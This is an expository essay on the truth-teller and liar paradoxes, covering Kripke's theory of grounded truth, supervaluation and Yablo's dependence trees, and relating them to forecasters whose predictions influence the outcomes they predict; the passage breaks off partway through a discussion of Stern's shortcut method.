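# The truth-teller sentence and ungrounded self-reference as a model of indeterminate self-prediction

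## The truth-teller, the liar and a predictor asked about its own answer

The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". Logicians have mostly studied it alongside the more famous liar, "This sentence is not true", which is often credited to Eubulides the Megarian, who lived in the fourth century BC. Calling the liar either true or false leads to a contradiction. One can call the truth-teller either true or false without contradiction, and nothing else in the world seems to bear on which is right. A forecaster can be in a similar position when its forecast influences the outcome, because several different answers would each turn out correct once given. The subject here is how far that resemblance goes and whether it helps to explain what such a forecaster's answer rests on.

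From here on, K is the truth-teller, a sentence that says only that K is true, and L is the liar, a sentence that says only that L is not true.

### Running the suppositions

The reasoning about both sentences uses the truth schema, the principle that a sentence is true exactly when what it says is so. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. In 1935, the logician Alfred Tarski made this schema a condition on any adequate definition of truth. In symbols, it is T⟨φ⟩ ↔ φ, where φ is any sentence, ⟨φ⟩ is a name for that sentence and T means "is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the schema into "capture", the inference from a sentence to the claim that it is true, and "release", the inference from that claim back to the sentence.

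If L is true, then by release what L says is so. L says that L is not true, so L is not true, which contradicts the assumption. If instead L is not true, then what L says is so, and by capture L is true, which is again a contradiction.

Replying that L is neither true nor false does much less to block the paradox than the same reply does for "This sentence is false". The argument about that version has to assume that every sentence is either true or false, so the reply has some force there. But a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, and L means only that L is not true, so L would then be true.

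The truth-teller K can consistently be supposed true or not true. If K is true, then what it says is so, since it says that K is true. If K is not true, then what it says is not so, and by the schema K is not true. Substituting the liar L into the schema gives T⟨L⟩ ↔ ¬T⟨L⟩, which no truth value for L can satisfy. Substituting K gives T⟨K⟩ ↔ T⟨K⟩, which any truth value for K satisfies. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, calls L's truth value overdetermined and K's underdetermined.

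Self-reference alone does not produce either condition. "This sentence contains four words" is about itself and is simply false, because it contains five. K is a problem because one could find out whether it is true only by checking whether it is true. The same problem can arise without a sentence that mentions itself. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, points to a pair of sentences that each say the other is true, and to an endless series in which each sentence says the next one is true. No sentence in the series refers to itself, even indirectly, yet "all true" and "all false" both satisfy the schema. He calls K and sentences like it *ungrounded*, meaning that one cannot reach their truth value step by step from facts that do not involve truth.

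### How a sentence comes to be about itself

When people first meet L, many suspect that the words "this sentence" are a cheat and want to forbid them. A successful ban would also rule out K, leaving little to compare a predictor with. But the ban is hard to defend because self-reference is so easy to produce.

The simplest way to make a sentence refer to itself is to name it. Kripke takes the string of marks "Jack is short" and names it "Jack". The marks exist before anyone interprets them, so one can name them first and read them as English afterwards. They then form a true sentence that says of itself that it is short. Kripke remarks that it would be odd to permit the name "Harry" for those marks and prohibit "Jack". K can be constructed the same way, by writing down the marks "K is true" and naming them K.

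Self-reference can also happen by accident. Someone might write "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realizing that it is the one in room 101. Kripke's own example takes two speakers. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones has made no others. Then Jones's remark is true exactly when Nixon's is false, and Nixon's is true exactly when Jones's is true, so together they form a liar paradox. If Jones had said "true" instead of "false", they would form a truth-teller. Both remarks are ordinary English, and Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's form or meaning can identify all the problem cases, because whether a sentence is a problem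 can depend on what other people happen to have said. Similarly, a prediction question that looks ordinary can depend on its own answer.

The other route to self-reference runs through arithmetic, and it persuaded logicians that a ban would rule out too much. In his 1931 paper on the incompleteness of formal systems, Kurt Gödel assigned a number to every formula, so that claims about formulas became claims about numbers. For any property Q of formulas that the system can express in this way, there is a formula with one blank, "the formula that results from putting the number x into the blank of formula number x has property Q". If this formula has number n, putting n into its blank gives a sentence to the effect that the result of putting n into formula number n has property Q. That result is the sentence itself. The sentence therefore refers to itself by describing how it is constructed,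 without using the word "this" or quoting itself. The general result is the *diagonal lemma*, which states that for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that the system proves ψ ↔ φ⟨ψ⟩. Gödel took unprovability as the property and obtained a sentence to the effect that it is itself unprovable.

Gödel added a footnote saying that his sentence "involves no faulty circularity", because it only turns out afterwards, almost by chance, to be the one it describes. Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, shows that a more direct construction is not viciously circular either, though a reader could infer from the footnote that it would be. He lists all the formulas with one blank, A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on, and adds to the language a new name for each, a₁, a₂ and so on. For each name he adds an axiom that aᵢ is the number of the formula Aᵢ(aᵢ), so the name refers to a formula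 that contains it, just as "Jack" can name the sentence "Jack is short". The additions are harmless because each new name stands for a particular number, and replacing the names with ordinary numerals turns any proof in the larger system into a proof in the old one. Gödel's theorem then follows in the usual way, and the method gives a self-describing sentence for any property the language can define.

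The direct method has a further advantage for K, because naming singles it out as the sentence whose subject is K and whose predicate is "is true". The diagonal lemma delivers a sentence equivalent to its own truth, but this does not single K out, because given the truth schema every sentence is equivalent to its own truth, including "snow is white".

Truth is not among the properties that arithmetic can express about its own sentences. One has to add the predicate T, and Tarski proved that adding it together with the truth schema for every sentence makes the system inconsistent. His proof formalizes the reasoning about L given above. Arithmetic already guarantees self-reference, so avoiding the inconsistency requires giving up some other assumption.

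### A predictor whose forecast moves the outcome

Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability p that a certain lamp will be on at noon. The announcement goes to a controller, which may or may not take account of it. Let the *response function* f(p) be the probability that the lamp would be on if the forecaster announced p. A prediction is *self-consistent* if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct after it has been announced. Such a p is called a fixed point of f. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this set-up to study how to reward an expert, human or AI, whose forecasts affect what they predict. In most of the paper, f(p) is the expert's own belief given that it has announced p, but for the lamp we can take it to be the probability the controller produces.

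Most people picture prediction as a case where the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the controller ignores the announcement and switches the lamp on with probability 0.3. Then f(p) = 0.3 for every p, so 0.3 is the one correct answer, and a forecaster who announces 0.8 is wrong by 0.5.

Suppose the controller instead switches the lamp on whenever p is below 0.5 and leaves it off otherwise. Since f then takes only the values 0 and 1, no other forecast could be self-consistent. These two fail as well, because announcing 0 makes the probability 1 and announcing 1 makes it 0. The forecaster has no correct answer to give and is in the same position as someone trying to classify L.

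Finally, suppose the controller switches the lamp on with exactly the probability announced, so that f(p) = p. Announcing 0.2 would then be correct, but so would announcing 0.9 or any other probability, just as either truth value is consistent for K.

The parallel with L is fragile because it depends on the jump at 0.5. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, a response function without jumps always has at least one fixed point, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single event, the graph of such a function starts at or above the diagonal on the left and ends at or below it on the right, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If a controller works against the forecast smoothly, with f(p) = 1 − p, the forecaster can correctly answer 0.5. If the forecaster could answer only 0 or 1, just as L can only be called "true" or "not true", it would have no correct answer.

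The exact parallel with K is also easily lost. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. With a starting probability of 0.3, a forecast of p produces a probability of f(p) = αp + 0.3(1 − α), where α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the pull. At α = 0 this is the controller that ignores the forecast, and at α = 1 it is the one that copies it. A forecast is correct when f(p) = p. For any α below 1, even 0.99, the only correct forecast is 0.3, while at α = 1 every forecast is correct. Still, at α = 0.99 a forecaster who announces 0.8 brings about a probability of 0.795, an error of half a percentage point that hardly anyone would notice. In practice the forecaster is already close to K's position, although only 0.3 is strictly correct.

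Some cases have several correct answers, rather than just one or all of them, and these are probably more realistic. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of p leads to a run with a probability given by the response function f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 would be wrong, since it would produce a probability of about 0.25. But forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each be accurate, even though a run would be unlikely after the first and likely after the second.

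People commonly call such forecasts "self-fulfilling." In the comments on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant objects that a forecast of sunrise comes true without being self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway. The person replying agrees and suggests keeping the word for cases with at least two fixed points. By that definition, the bank forecast is self-fulfilling but the constant 0.3 is not.

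### "Will you answer yes to this question?"

In the examples so far, a forecast affects the event through a controller or a crowd of depositors. Nothing comes between them when a predictor is asked about the answer it is giving: "Will you answer yes to this question?" Either reply is correct, since answering yes makes it true that the predictor answers yes, and answering no makes it true that it doesn't. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the response function is f(p) = p restricted to the points 0 and 1.

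The question "Will you answer no to this question?" is the counterpart of L. A predictor that answers yes is wrong because it did not answer no, and one that answers no is wrong because it did.

Both questions appear in slightly different form in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008). The puzzle involves three gods, one who always speaks truly, one who always speaks falsely and one who answers at random. If the truthful god is asked whether he is about to reply with the word that means no, he cannot answer truthfully, and in the paper his head explodes. The lying god's head explodes when he is asked whether he is about to reply with the word that means yes, because either word would be a true answer and he needs a false one. The truthful god could answer that second question honestly with either word, and the rules of the puzzle don't determine which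 he would give.

### Consistency, cause and justification

Three questions about a predictor's answer are easy to confuse: which answers would be consistent, what causes the predictor to give its answer, and what justifies giving that answer rather than another. When the controller is set at 0.3, hardly anyone would think to separate them. The setting makes 0.3 the only consistent answer, evidence about the setting justifies announcing it, and in a competent forecaster that evidence also causes the announcement.

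The yes/no question shows how an answer's consistency, cause and justification differ. Two programs might both reply "yes", one because a line of its code returns "yes" to every question beginning with "Will", and the other because it drew a random bit that came up yes. Both replies are consistent, and "no" would have been consistent too. The replies have different causes, and an engineer could trace each of them without running into any puzzle about truth. It is harder to say what would justify either reply. "Yes" turned out to be correct, but that is no reason to have preferred it, since "no" would also have been correct. Someone who had read the first program's code would have had an excellent reason to expect "yes", but it is much less clear whether the program could use the same reason for its own reply.

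## No truth value: Kripke's account of grounded and ungrounded sentences

K can consistently be either true or false, but it doesn't follow that it is one or the other. Kripke showed how a language could contain the word "true" and leave K without a truth value. His construction starts from facts that have nothing to do with truth, adds truth values only where those facts settle them, and stops when nothing more follows. We can also use it to work out what would happen if we gave K a value.

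### A partly defined predicate

Kripke imagines explaining the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it. The learner is told that they may call a sentence true exactly when they are entitled to assert the sentence itself, and may deny that it is true exactly when they are entitled to deny the sentence itself. A learner who knows that snow is white can therefore call "Snow is white" true. At first, the learner can't apply this rule to sentences that themselves contain the word "true", because they don't understand those sentences yet. But once they have called "Snow is white" true, they can assert "'Snow is white' is true", and so can call that sentence true too.

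To make this precise, Kripke interprets the predicate T by two sets of sentences that share no members. T is true of the sentences in the first set, its *extension*, and false of those in the second, its *antiextension*. T is undefined for any sentence in neither set.

A language with such gaps needs rules for compound sentences whose parts may be undefined. Kripke mainly uses the *strong Kleene rules*, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is true if A is false, false if A is true, and otherwise undefined. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise undefined. A generalization such as "Everything Jones says is true" is true if every instance is true, false if at least one instance is false, and otherwise undefined. "Snow is white or L" is therefore true even if L has no value. Kripke insists that "undefined" is not a third truth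 value, just as leaving a mathematical function undefined at some point does not introduce an extra number.

### Six sentences, stage by stage

Take a toy language with just these six sentences and their negations:

- W: Snow is white.
- T⟨W⟩: W is true.
- K: K is true.
- L: L is not true.
- K ∨ ¬K: K or not K.
- E: Either E or its negation is true.

At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. W doesn't contain T, so it is already true. The other five involve T, and the rules leave them all undefined. K ∨ ¬K is undefined even though it has the form of a logical truth, because the rule for "or" requires a true part, and neither K nor ¬K is true yet.

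At stage 1, the extension of T contains every sentence that was true at stage 0, and the antiextension contains every sentence that was false. W is now in the extension, so T⟨W⟩ is true. K would be true if it were in the extension and false if it were in the antiextension, but it is in neither, so it remains undefined. L, K ∨ ¬K and E also remain undefined.

At stage 2 the extension contains W and T⟨W⟩. Evaluating the six sentences again gives the same results, so the extension and antiextension form a fixed point. At a fixed point, any sentence A and the sentence T⟨A⟩ are both true, both false or both undefined, so Kripke can say that the language contains its own truth predicate. Tarski's proof that no language can do this applies only to languages without truth-value gaps.

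Once a sentence has a truth value, it keeps that value at every later stage. If "A or B" is true because A is true, a later value for B cannot change that. If "A or B" is undefined, a later stage can give it a value without changing an earlier one. The same holds for the other rules, so defining T for more sentences never changes a truth value that a sentence already has. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*, and the construction depends on it. If the rules counted an undefined sentence as not true, L would be true at stage 0, false at stage 1, true again at stage 2, and so on for ever.

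Richer languages need more stages. Suppose a language contains the series W, T⟨W⟩, T⟨T⟨W⟩⟩ and so on, along with the general sentence "Everything in this series is true". At any finite stage, T covers only finitely many members of the series, so the general sentence is undefined. A *limit stage* comes after all the finite stages and combines the truth values assigned at them. T then covers the entire series, and the general sentence is true. The process continues from the limit stage as before, with another limit stage after the next infinite run.

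The process must eventually reach a fixed point, where there is nothing new to add. Each stage before that leads to a verdict on at least one new sentence, and no verdict is ever withdrawn. The stages are numbered by the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and there are too many ordinals to match each one with a different sentence.

The result is the *least* fixed point, meaning that every other fixed point contains all its verdicts. The ordering compares how much has been settled and does not rank false below true the way one might rank a forecast of 0.1 below one of 0.9.

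*The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a set of lecture notes, reaches the same fixed point without using ordinals. The notes list conditions that a set of true sentences should meet, such as containing T⟨A⟩ whenever it contains A, and take the smallest set that meets them all. The only condition that could put K into the set is that K belongs there if K belongs there. Removing K from any set that meets the conditions leaves a set that still meets them, so the smallest one cannot contain K. The same reasoning excludes ¬K.

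### Starting with K true or K false

The process need not begin with T completely undefined. Kripke considers beginning with K already in the extension. K is then true at stage 0, because it says that K is true, so it remains in the extension at stage 1 and every later stage. K ∨ ¬K is also true, since K is. W and T⟨W⟩ receive the same values as before, and the process ends at a larger fixed point. The process can also begin with K in the antiextension. K is then false at every stage, and K ∨ ¬K is again true, because ¬K is.

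L has no value in any fixed point. If L were in the extension, T⟨L⟩ would be true, so L would be false and would belong in the antiextension. If L were in the antiextension, T⟨L⟩ would be false, so L would be true and would belong in the extension. Either way L would be in both sets, which cannot overlap.

The sentence E, "Either E or its negation is true," can be true but not false. If E is in the extension of the truth predicate, the first half of E is true, so E is true and stays in the extension. If E were false, its negation would be true, but that would make the second half of E true, and so E would be true as well.

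Kripke classifies sentences by their truth values across all the fixed points. A sentence is *grounded* if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and its *level* is the first stage at which it has one. It is *paradoxical* if it has no truth value in any fixed point. He calls a fixed point intrinsic if it gives no sentence a truth value that conflicts with the sentence's truth value in another fixed point. A sentence is *intrinsic* if it has a truth value in some intrinsic fixed point.

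| Sentence | Least fixed point | All fixed points | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | true | true in every one | grounded, level 0 |
| T⟨W⟩ | true | true in every one | grounded, level 1 |
| K | no value | true in some, false in some, no value in the rest | ungrounded, neither paradoxical nor intrinsic |
| L | no value | no value in any | ungrounded and paradoxical |
| K ∨ ¬K | no value | true in some, no value in the rest | ungrounded, neither paradoxical nor intrinsic |
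| E | no value | true in some, no value in the rest | ungrounded and intrinsic |

K ∨ ¬K and E have the same possible values but different classifications. A fixed point that makes K ∨ ¬K true must also make K true or false, and some other fixed point gives K the opposite value. Making E true requires no such choice. Walsh (2024), in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, proves that "grounded" and "paradoxical" can be defined in terms of which values a sentence can, must or cannot have across the fixed points, but "intrinsic" cannot. Whether a value is arbitrary also depends on what else would need a value along with it.

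The counterpart of E for a predictor is the question "Will you answer this question with yes or no?" Either answer would make "yes" correct, so "yes" is the only consistent answer. The predictor could also say nothing, in which case the correct answer would be "no", but giving that answer would make it incorrect.

### Why giving K a value is arbitrary

Any fixed point in which K has no value can be extended to one in which K is true and to another in which K is false. Kripke concludes that assigning K a truth value is arbitrary, though he doesn't say it would be a mistake. A speaker can call K either true or false and still follow the instruction given to the learner. A speaker who calls K true, for example, asserts both K and that K is true.

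Kripke shows that every fixed point extends to a *maximal* one, to which no more truth values can be added consistently. K has a value in every maximal fixed point, so someone who wanted a truth value for every sentence that can have one would have to give K a value, but would still have no reason to choose true over false.

Speakers also don't have to treat all truth-tellers alike, because deciding the value of one doesn't determine the value of another. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* constructs three truth-tellers and a fixed point in which one is true, one is false and one has no value. Walsh notes that there are infinitely many such sentences, and that for any finite number of them, every combination of "true", "false" and "neither" occurs in some fixed point.

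Intrinsic fixed points can settle more sentences than the least fixed point does without making arbitrary choices. Because they never conflict with one another, all the truth values they assign can be combined into a single *largest intrinsic fixed point*. Kripke describes it as the largest interpretation of "true" that fits our intuitive idea of truth and "makes no arbitrary choices in truth assignments". It makes E true but gives no value to K or to K ∨ ¬K. There is no largest fixed point overall, because no fixed point can make K both true and false.

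Čulina argues in *How to Conquer the Liar and Enthrone the Logical Concept of Truth* that the largest intrinsic fixed point is the right model of truth. On this view, we ordinarily determine whether a sentence is true by working through the sentences its value depends on, but this method sometimes fails. It fails for K because we can assign K either truth or falsehood "with equal mistrust". Kripke thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model, but he makes no firm recommendation and isn't sure there is a fact about which fixed point English follows.

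Given that uncertainty, the construction shows only that facts about snow, and about anything else besides truth, never lead to a value for K. Concluding that K has no truth value also requires the principle that a sentence is true or false only if it gets its value from such facts, or at least without an arbitrary choice. This principle is plausible, but someone who rejected it could accept every theorem above and still believe that K is, say, false.

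### Nixon and Dean

Before Kripke, the standard approach to the liar was Tarski's hierarchy of languages. The hierarchy splits "true" into a series of predicates: "true₁" for sentences that don't mention truth, "true₂" for sentences that may contain "true₁", and so on. Each predicate applies only to sentences at lower levels, which excludes both K and L.

Kripke objects that ordinary speakers cannot choose the right level in advance. Suppose that Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, says:

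> All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false.

To cover everything Nixon said, Dean would need to pick a level above all of Nixon's remarks. But some of those remarks may be about whether other people told the truth, so their levels depend on what those people said. If Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false, and each man means to include the other's remark, then each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

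Even so, we can often work out who is right. Suppose Dean has made one other remark about Watergate, which is true and doesn't mention truth. That remark makes Nixon's sweeping claim false. Dean's sweeping claim is then true if everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false, and false if any of it is true.

Kripke's construction reproduces this reasoning. Dean's other remark has a truth value at stage 0. At stage 1 it provides a false instance of Nixon's generalization, which is enough to make the generalization false. If Nixon's other remarks are false and don't mention truth either, Dean's claim is true at stage 2. The levels of the two claims depend on who said what.

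If neither man had said anything else about Watergate, each claim would amount to saying that the other is false. One could then consistently suppose that Dean's is true and Nixon's false, or the reverse, and neither claim would have a truth value in the least fixed point. The wording would be unchanged, and both men might be unaware of the problem. So whether a sentence is grounded, like whether it is paradoxical, can depend on what other people happen to have said.

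### What K depends on

Kripke's construction starts from the facts and works upwards. Yablo (1982), in *Grounding, dependence, and paradox*, starts from a sentence and asks what its truth value depends on, what that depends on in turn, and whether the process ever reaches facts that don't involve truth. These dependencies form a tree. The truth of T⟨W⟩ depends on the truth of W, which depends on a fact about snow, where the branch ends. The truth of "A or B" depends on the truth of one part, while its falsity depends on the falsity of both. A sentence is grounded and true if its truth has a tree in which every branch ends in a fact. The sentences that meet this condition are exactly those that are true in Kripke's least fixed point.

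The trees also explain how K and L fail. The truth of K depends on the truth of K, and so on without end, and its falsity depends on its falsity in the same way. Neither of K's trees reaches a fact or contains a contradiction. In the tree for the truth of L, the truth of L depends on its falsity, which depends on its truth, so the tree contains a contradiction. The tree for the falsity of L contains one too.

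In his later paper Yablo uses the trees to show that ungrounded sentences can differ greatly in how they relate to the facts. His example is the philosopher G. E. Moore saying "Everything I say is true", when everything else Moore says is true. The claim covers itself, so it is ungrounded, and like K it can consistently be called true or false. But it seems much closer to being true than K does. In the tree for its truth, Moore's claim keeps reappearing, each time alongside branches that end in facts, such as the fact that ice is cold. Yablo calls such a tree *tethered*. The tree for its falsity, like both of K's trees, has no branches that end in facts.

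However, a tethered tree for its truth is not enough to make a sentence acceptable. Yablo borrows an example from Vann McGee in which two sentences each say that the other is false and that ice is cold. Each has a consistent tethered tree for its truth, but they cannot both be true, and there is no reason to favour one over the other. Yablo therefore requires that a sentence have a consistent tethered tree for its truth and none for its falsity. Moore's claim passes this test and K does not. If one of Moore's other statements had been false, his claim could no longer have been true, but no change in the facts outside the language would rule out either value for K.

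In *What Truth Depends On*, Leitgeb (2005) defines dependence differently and keeps classical logic. A sentence depends on a set of sentences if its truth value can change only if T applies to different members of that set. T⟨W⟩ depends only on W, and K depends only on itself. Leitgeb builds up the grounded sentences by starting with those whose truth value doesn't vary with what T applies to, then repeatedly adding those that depend only on sentences already included. K is never added, because it would already have to be included.

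Leitgeb first disagrees with Kripke over K ∨ ¬K. This sentence is true in classical logic whether or not T applies to K, so it depends on nothing, and Leitgeb counts it as grounded and true. That seems a point in Leitgeb's favour if one thinks that a logical truth shouldn't require K to have a truth value. However, Kripke allows for rules other than Kleene's, and the supervaluational ones also make K ∨ ¬K true.

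Leitgeb's definition gives the stranger result for "Either W is true or L". Kripke counts the sentence as grounded because its first part is true. Leitgeb counts it as ungrounded because, if T did not apply to W, changing whether T applies to L could change the sentence's value. Leitgeb recognizes this as a possible weakness and suggests asking what a sentence depends on given the truths already established. Meadows examines this problem in *Truth, Dependence and Supervaluation* and finds that something is missing from Leitgeb's original definition.

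On either account, K depends only on itself. But Leitgeb's relation doesn't distinguish K from L, because L also depends only on itself. They differ in the direction of the dependence, since applying T to K makes K true, while applying T to L makes L false. A controller that copies the forecast, with f(p) = p, differs in much the same way from one that works against it, with f(p) = 1 − p.

### Can one say that K is ungrounded?

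In the least fixed point, K is not in the extension of T. But the sentence "K is not true", like K itself, has no truth value there, because T⟨K⟩ is undefined and the negation of an undefined sentence is undefined. The theory's description of K as not true is therefore not a truth of the language it describes. Kripke admits that one has to move to a richer language to state it, and writes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

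Adding a word for "grounded" does not remove the difficulty, as Leitgeb shows for his own version of groundedness. Suppose a formula without T picked out exactly the grounded sentences. The sentence "Every grounded sentence is true or has a true negation" would then depend only on grounded sentences, so it would be grounded too. It would then have to depend on itself. But the sentences that a grounded sentence must depend on have to be counted as grounded before it is, so it cannot be among them. So no such formula exists.

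Kripke's main reply is that "grounded" and "paradoxical" are technical terms. His model describes the language at an earlier stage, when ordinary speakers used the word "true" but philosophers had not yet reflected on how it works. This reply is reasonable for the Nixon and Dean example. It is less convincing for someone who hears K for the first time, thinks for a minute and says "Well, that isn't true or false". That person seems to be speaking ordinary English and saying something correct.

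His other suggestion is to *close off* the predicate by taking a fixed point and making T false of every sentence outside its extension. "K is not true" and "L is not true" both become true. The truth schema still holds for any sentence that had a value before the change, but it fails for L, which is now true although T is false of it. Kripke infers that T now expresses truth for the language as it was before closing off, and that truth for the new language requires a new predicate. Čulina accepts the same construction but describes it as one language with two ways of evaluating sentences. The first way sometimes fails, and the second lets speakers report the failure without changing what any of their words mean. It is debatable whether this removes the hierarchy or only moves it from the words to the evaluations.

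Leitgeb's theory aims only to identify a class of sentences for which the truth schema holds, and he sees no need for the theory to be expressible in the language it is about. This seems enough for understanding K, because a person can reason about K in a language that can express why it is ungrounded.

Closing off has a different effect on K than on L. K says that K is true, and closing off the least fixed point makes T false of K, so K becomes false. The schema still holds for K, since K and T⟨K⟩ are both false. We can then truly say in the language that K is not true, but only because closing off made K false when nothing favored false over true. Similarly, if a predictor returns no answer to "Will you answer yes to this question?", it fails to answer yes, and an observer can truthfully say so.

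## Either value, neither settled: supervaluation and the revision theory

Under Kleene's rules, K ∨ ¬K has no truth value because K has none, even though it would be true whichever value K had. Logicians have developed two approaches that consider the values K could have. In supervaluation, a sentence counts as true if it would be true however the missing values were filled in. In the revision theory of truth, one guesses the missing values, then keeps correcting the guess and sees what happens. On both approaches, K could have either value and the facts don't settle which, but the two have led to different views of what that means.

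### Filling the gaps in every way at once

Bas van Fraassen introduced supervaluation in 1966 to deal with names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has a white tail" may be neither true nor false, because Pegasus doesn't exist, but "Pegasus has a white tail or doesn't" would be true whichever value the first sentence had. Kripke suggested treating gaps in the truth predicate the same way, as an alternative to Kleene's rules.

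Let X be the set of sentences that count as true so far. A sentence counts as false if its negation is in X. A *precisification* of X is a set X′ that contains everything in X and possibly more, with T true of the sentences in X′ and false of all others. This leaves no gaps, so every sentence has an ordinary truth value on each precisification. The supervaluational jump J then leads from X to a new set:

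J(X) = the set of sentences that are true on every admissible precisification of X.

For now, a precisification is admissible if it never contains both a sentence and its negation. The construction otherwise follows Kripke's stages, starting with X empty and applying J repeatedly. Enlarging X can rule out precisifications but never adds any, so a sentence that is true on all of them remains so. J is therefore monotonic, and the process reaches a least fixed point, which again is contained in every other fixed point.

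In the toy language, W is true on every precisification because it doesn't contain T, so it enters the set at the first jump. K is true on the precisifications that contain K and false on the others, so neither K nor ¬K enters. L is false on the precisifications that contain L and true on the others, so neither L nor ¬L enters. But K ∨ ¬K does enter at the first jump, because either K or ¬K is true on every precisification. The second jump adds T⟨W⟩ and T⟨K ∨ ¬K⟩. K itself never enters, because as long as X contains neither K nor ¬K, some precisifications of X contain K and others don't, so the next stage contains neither.

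### Which precisifications count

How much supervaluation settles depends on which precisifications are admissible. *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (Dopico and Hayashi, 2024) sets out the four conditions that logicians usually discuss. The table shows what each condition implies about three sentences in its least fixed point.

| A precisification of X may be | "0 = 1" is not true | K and ¬K are not both true | K is true or ¬K is true |
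|---|---|---|---|
| any set containing X | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| any such set without a sentence whose negation is in X | true | unsettled | unsettled |
| any such set that is consistent | true | true | unsettled |
| any such set that is maximally consistent | true | true | true |

Under the loosest condition, one precisification always contains every sentence in the language. As Dopico and Hayashi point out, a theory built this way cannot imply that any sentence is untrue, not even "0 = 1". For K to be false is for K not to be true, so no fixed point can make K false, although some make it true. This asymmetry between K's two values is a good reason not to use this condition to study K.

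The second condition excludes "0 = 1" once its negation is in X. But it allows a precisification to contain both K and ¬K, because X contains neither. The third condition, consistency, rules that out. It still allows precisifications that contain neither K nor ¬K, and on those "K is true or ¬K is true" is false.

A maximally consistent set contains either A or ¬A for every sentence A, so "K is true or ¬K is true" always holds on the fourth condition. This fits the idea that K must have one value or the other even if nothing determines which. Let E be the sentence "Either E or its negation is true". The fourth condition also makes E true at the first jump, whereas on Kleene's rules E is true only in larger fixed points.

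However, under maximal consistency, "K is true or ¬K is true" belongs to the final set of truths even though neither K nor ¬K does. So if we take that set as the extension of T and evaluate the sentence in the ordinary way, it is false. Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025) therefore say in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* that the scheme is not "classically sound". This can't happen under the consistency condition, because the final set is one of its own precisifications, and everything in it must be true on all of them. Dopico and Hayashi give axioms for the second and fourth conditions, adding to Andrea Cantini's earlier axioms for the third. The axioms for maximal consistency prove fewer theorems of arithmetic than the others do.

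### A true disjunction with no true part

The obvious objection to supervaluation is that it makes K ∨ ¬K true without making either K or ¬K true. We normally think a disjunction "A or B" is true because A is true or because B is. Under supervaluation, the values of a disjunction's parts don't always determine its truth value. K ∨ K and K ∨ ¬K both join two sentences that have no value, but only the second is true.

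Defenders of supervaluation reply that some truths depend on how sentences are related and don't require the sentences themselves to have values. Kit Fine called these *penumbral* truths in a 1975 paper on vagueness. If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, "It is red" and "It is orange" are both unsettled. But "It is red or orange" is true, because the patch falls on one side or the other wherever we draw the line. Similarly, exactly one of K and ¬K is true on any precisification.

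Vann McGee's 1991 book *Truth, Vagueness, and Paradox* treats "true" as a vague word and distinguishes being true from being *definitely* true. A sentence is definitely true if the rules for using its words, together with the non-linguistic facts, determine that it is true. If we read the supervaluational fixed point as the set of definite truths, K ∨ ¬K is definitely true, while K is neither definitely true nor definitely untrue. This considerably weakens the objection, since "definitely, A or B" is not meant to imply "definitely A, or definitely B". It also allows a speaker to say that K is not definitely true without concluding that K is untrue, the conclusion that closing off the truth predicate led to.

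It is less clear what it would mean for K to be true but not definitely true. When someone is borderline bald, we can count their hairs, and the only open question is how few hairs make a person bald. Nothing about K corresponds to the hair count. Supervaluation can treat K like a borderline case because the logic is the same, but it doesn't follow that K's indefiniteness has the same source.

Supervaluation still excludes some disjunctions that have no true disjunct. Let K₁ and K₂ be two separate truth-tellers, and consider the claim that at least one of them is false, ¬K₁ ∨ ¬K₂. Dopico and colleagues show that, under the second condition in the table, a consistent fixed point contains this claim only if it also contains ¬K₁ or ¬K₂. Otherwise, some precisification would make both truth-tellers true and the claim false. The same holds under the consistency condition. Under maximal consistency,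 however, if X starts with ¬K₁ ∨ ¬K₂, every maximally consistent precisification contains ¬K₁ or ¬K₂, so the claim survives without the theory settling which of the two truth-tellers is false.

### Shortcuts and other logics

Supervaluation requires surveying infinitely many precisifications, which makes its fixed points so complex that no system of axioms is true of exactly those fixed points. In 2018 Johannes Stern proposed a simpler method, which applies Kleene's rules and then adds everything that ordinary logic and arithmetic can prove from the results. K ∨ ¬K is included because logic alone proves it. Stern argued that this method has the same least fixed point as supervaluation and that axioms can describe the new method's fixed points exactly.

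In a 2025 paper, Dopico and colleagues, including Stern, find a mistake in that argument. Stern had given two formulations of the shortcut and wrongly taken them to be equivalent.

In the first formulation, every sentence in X has to pass the test again at each stage. The resulting least fixed point is smaller than the supervaluational one. The paper's counterexample uses a formula that yields a different truth-teller for each number, and combines these into an infinite series of compound sentences, each of which has a proof. But no finite proof establishes the generalization over the whole series, so the shortcut leaves it out.

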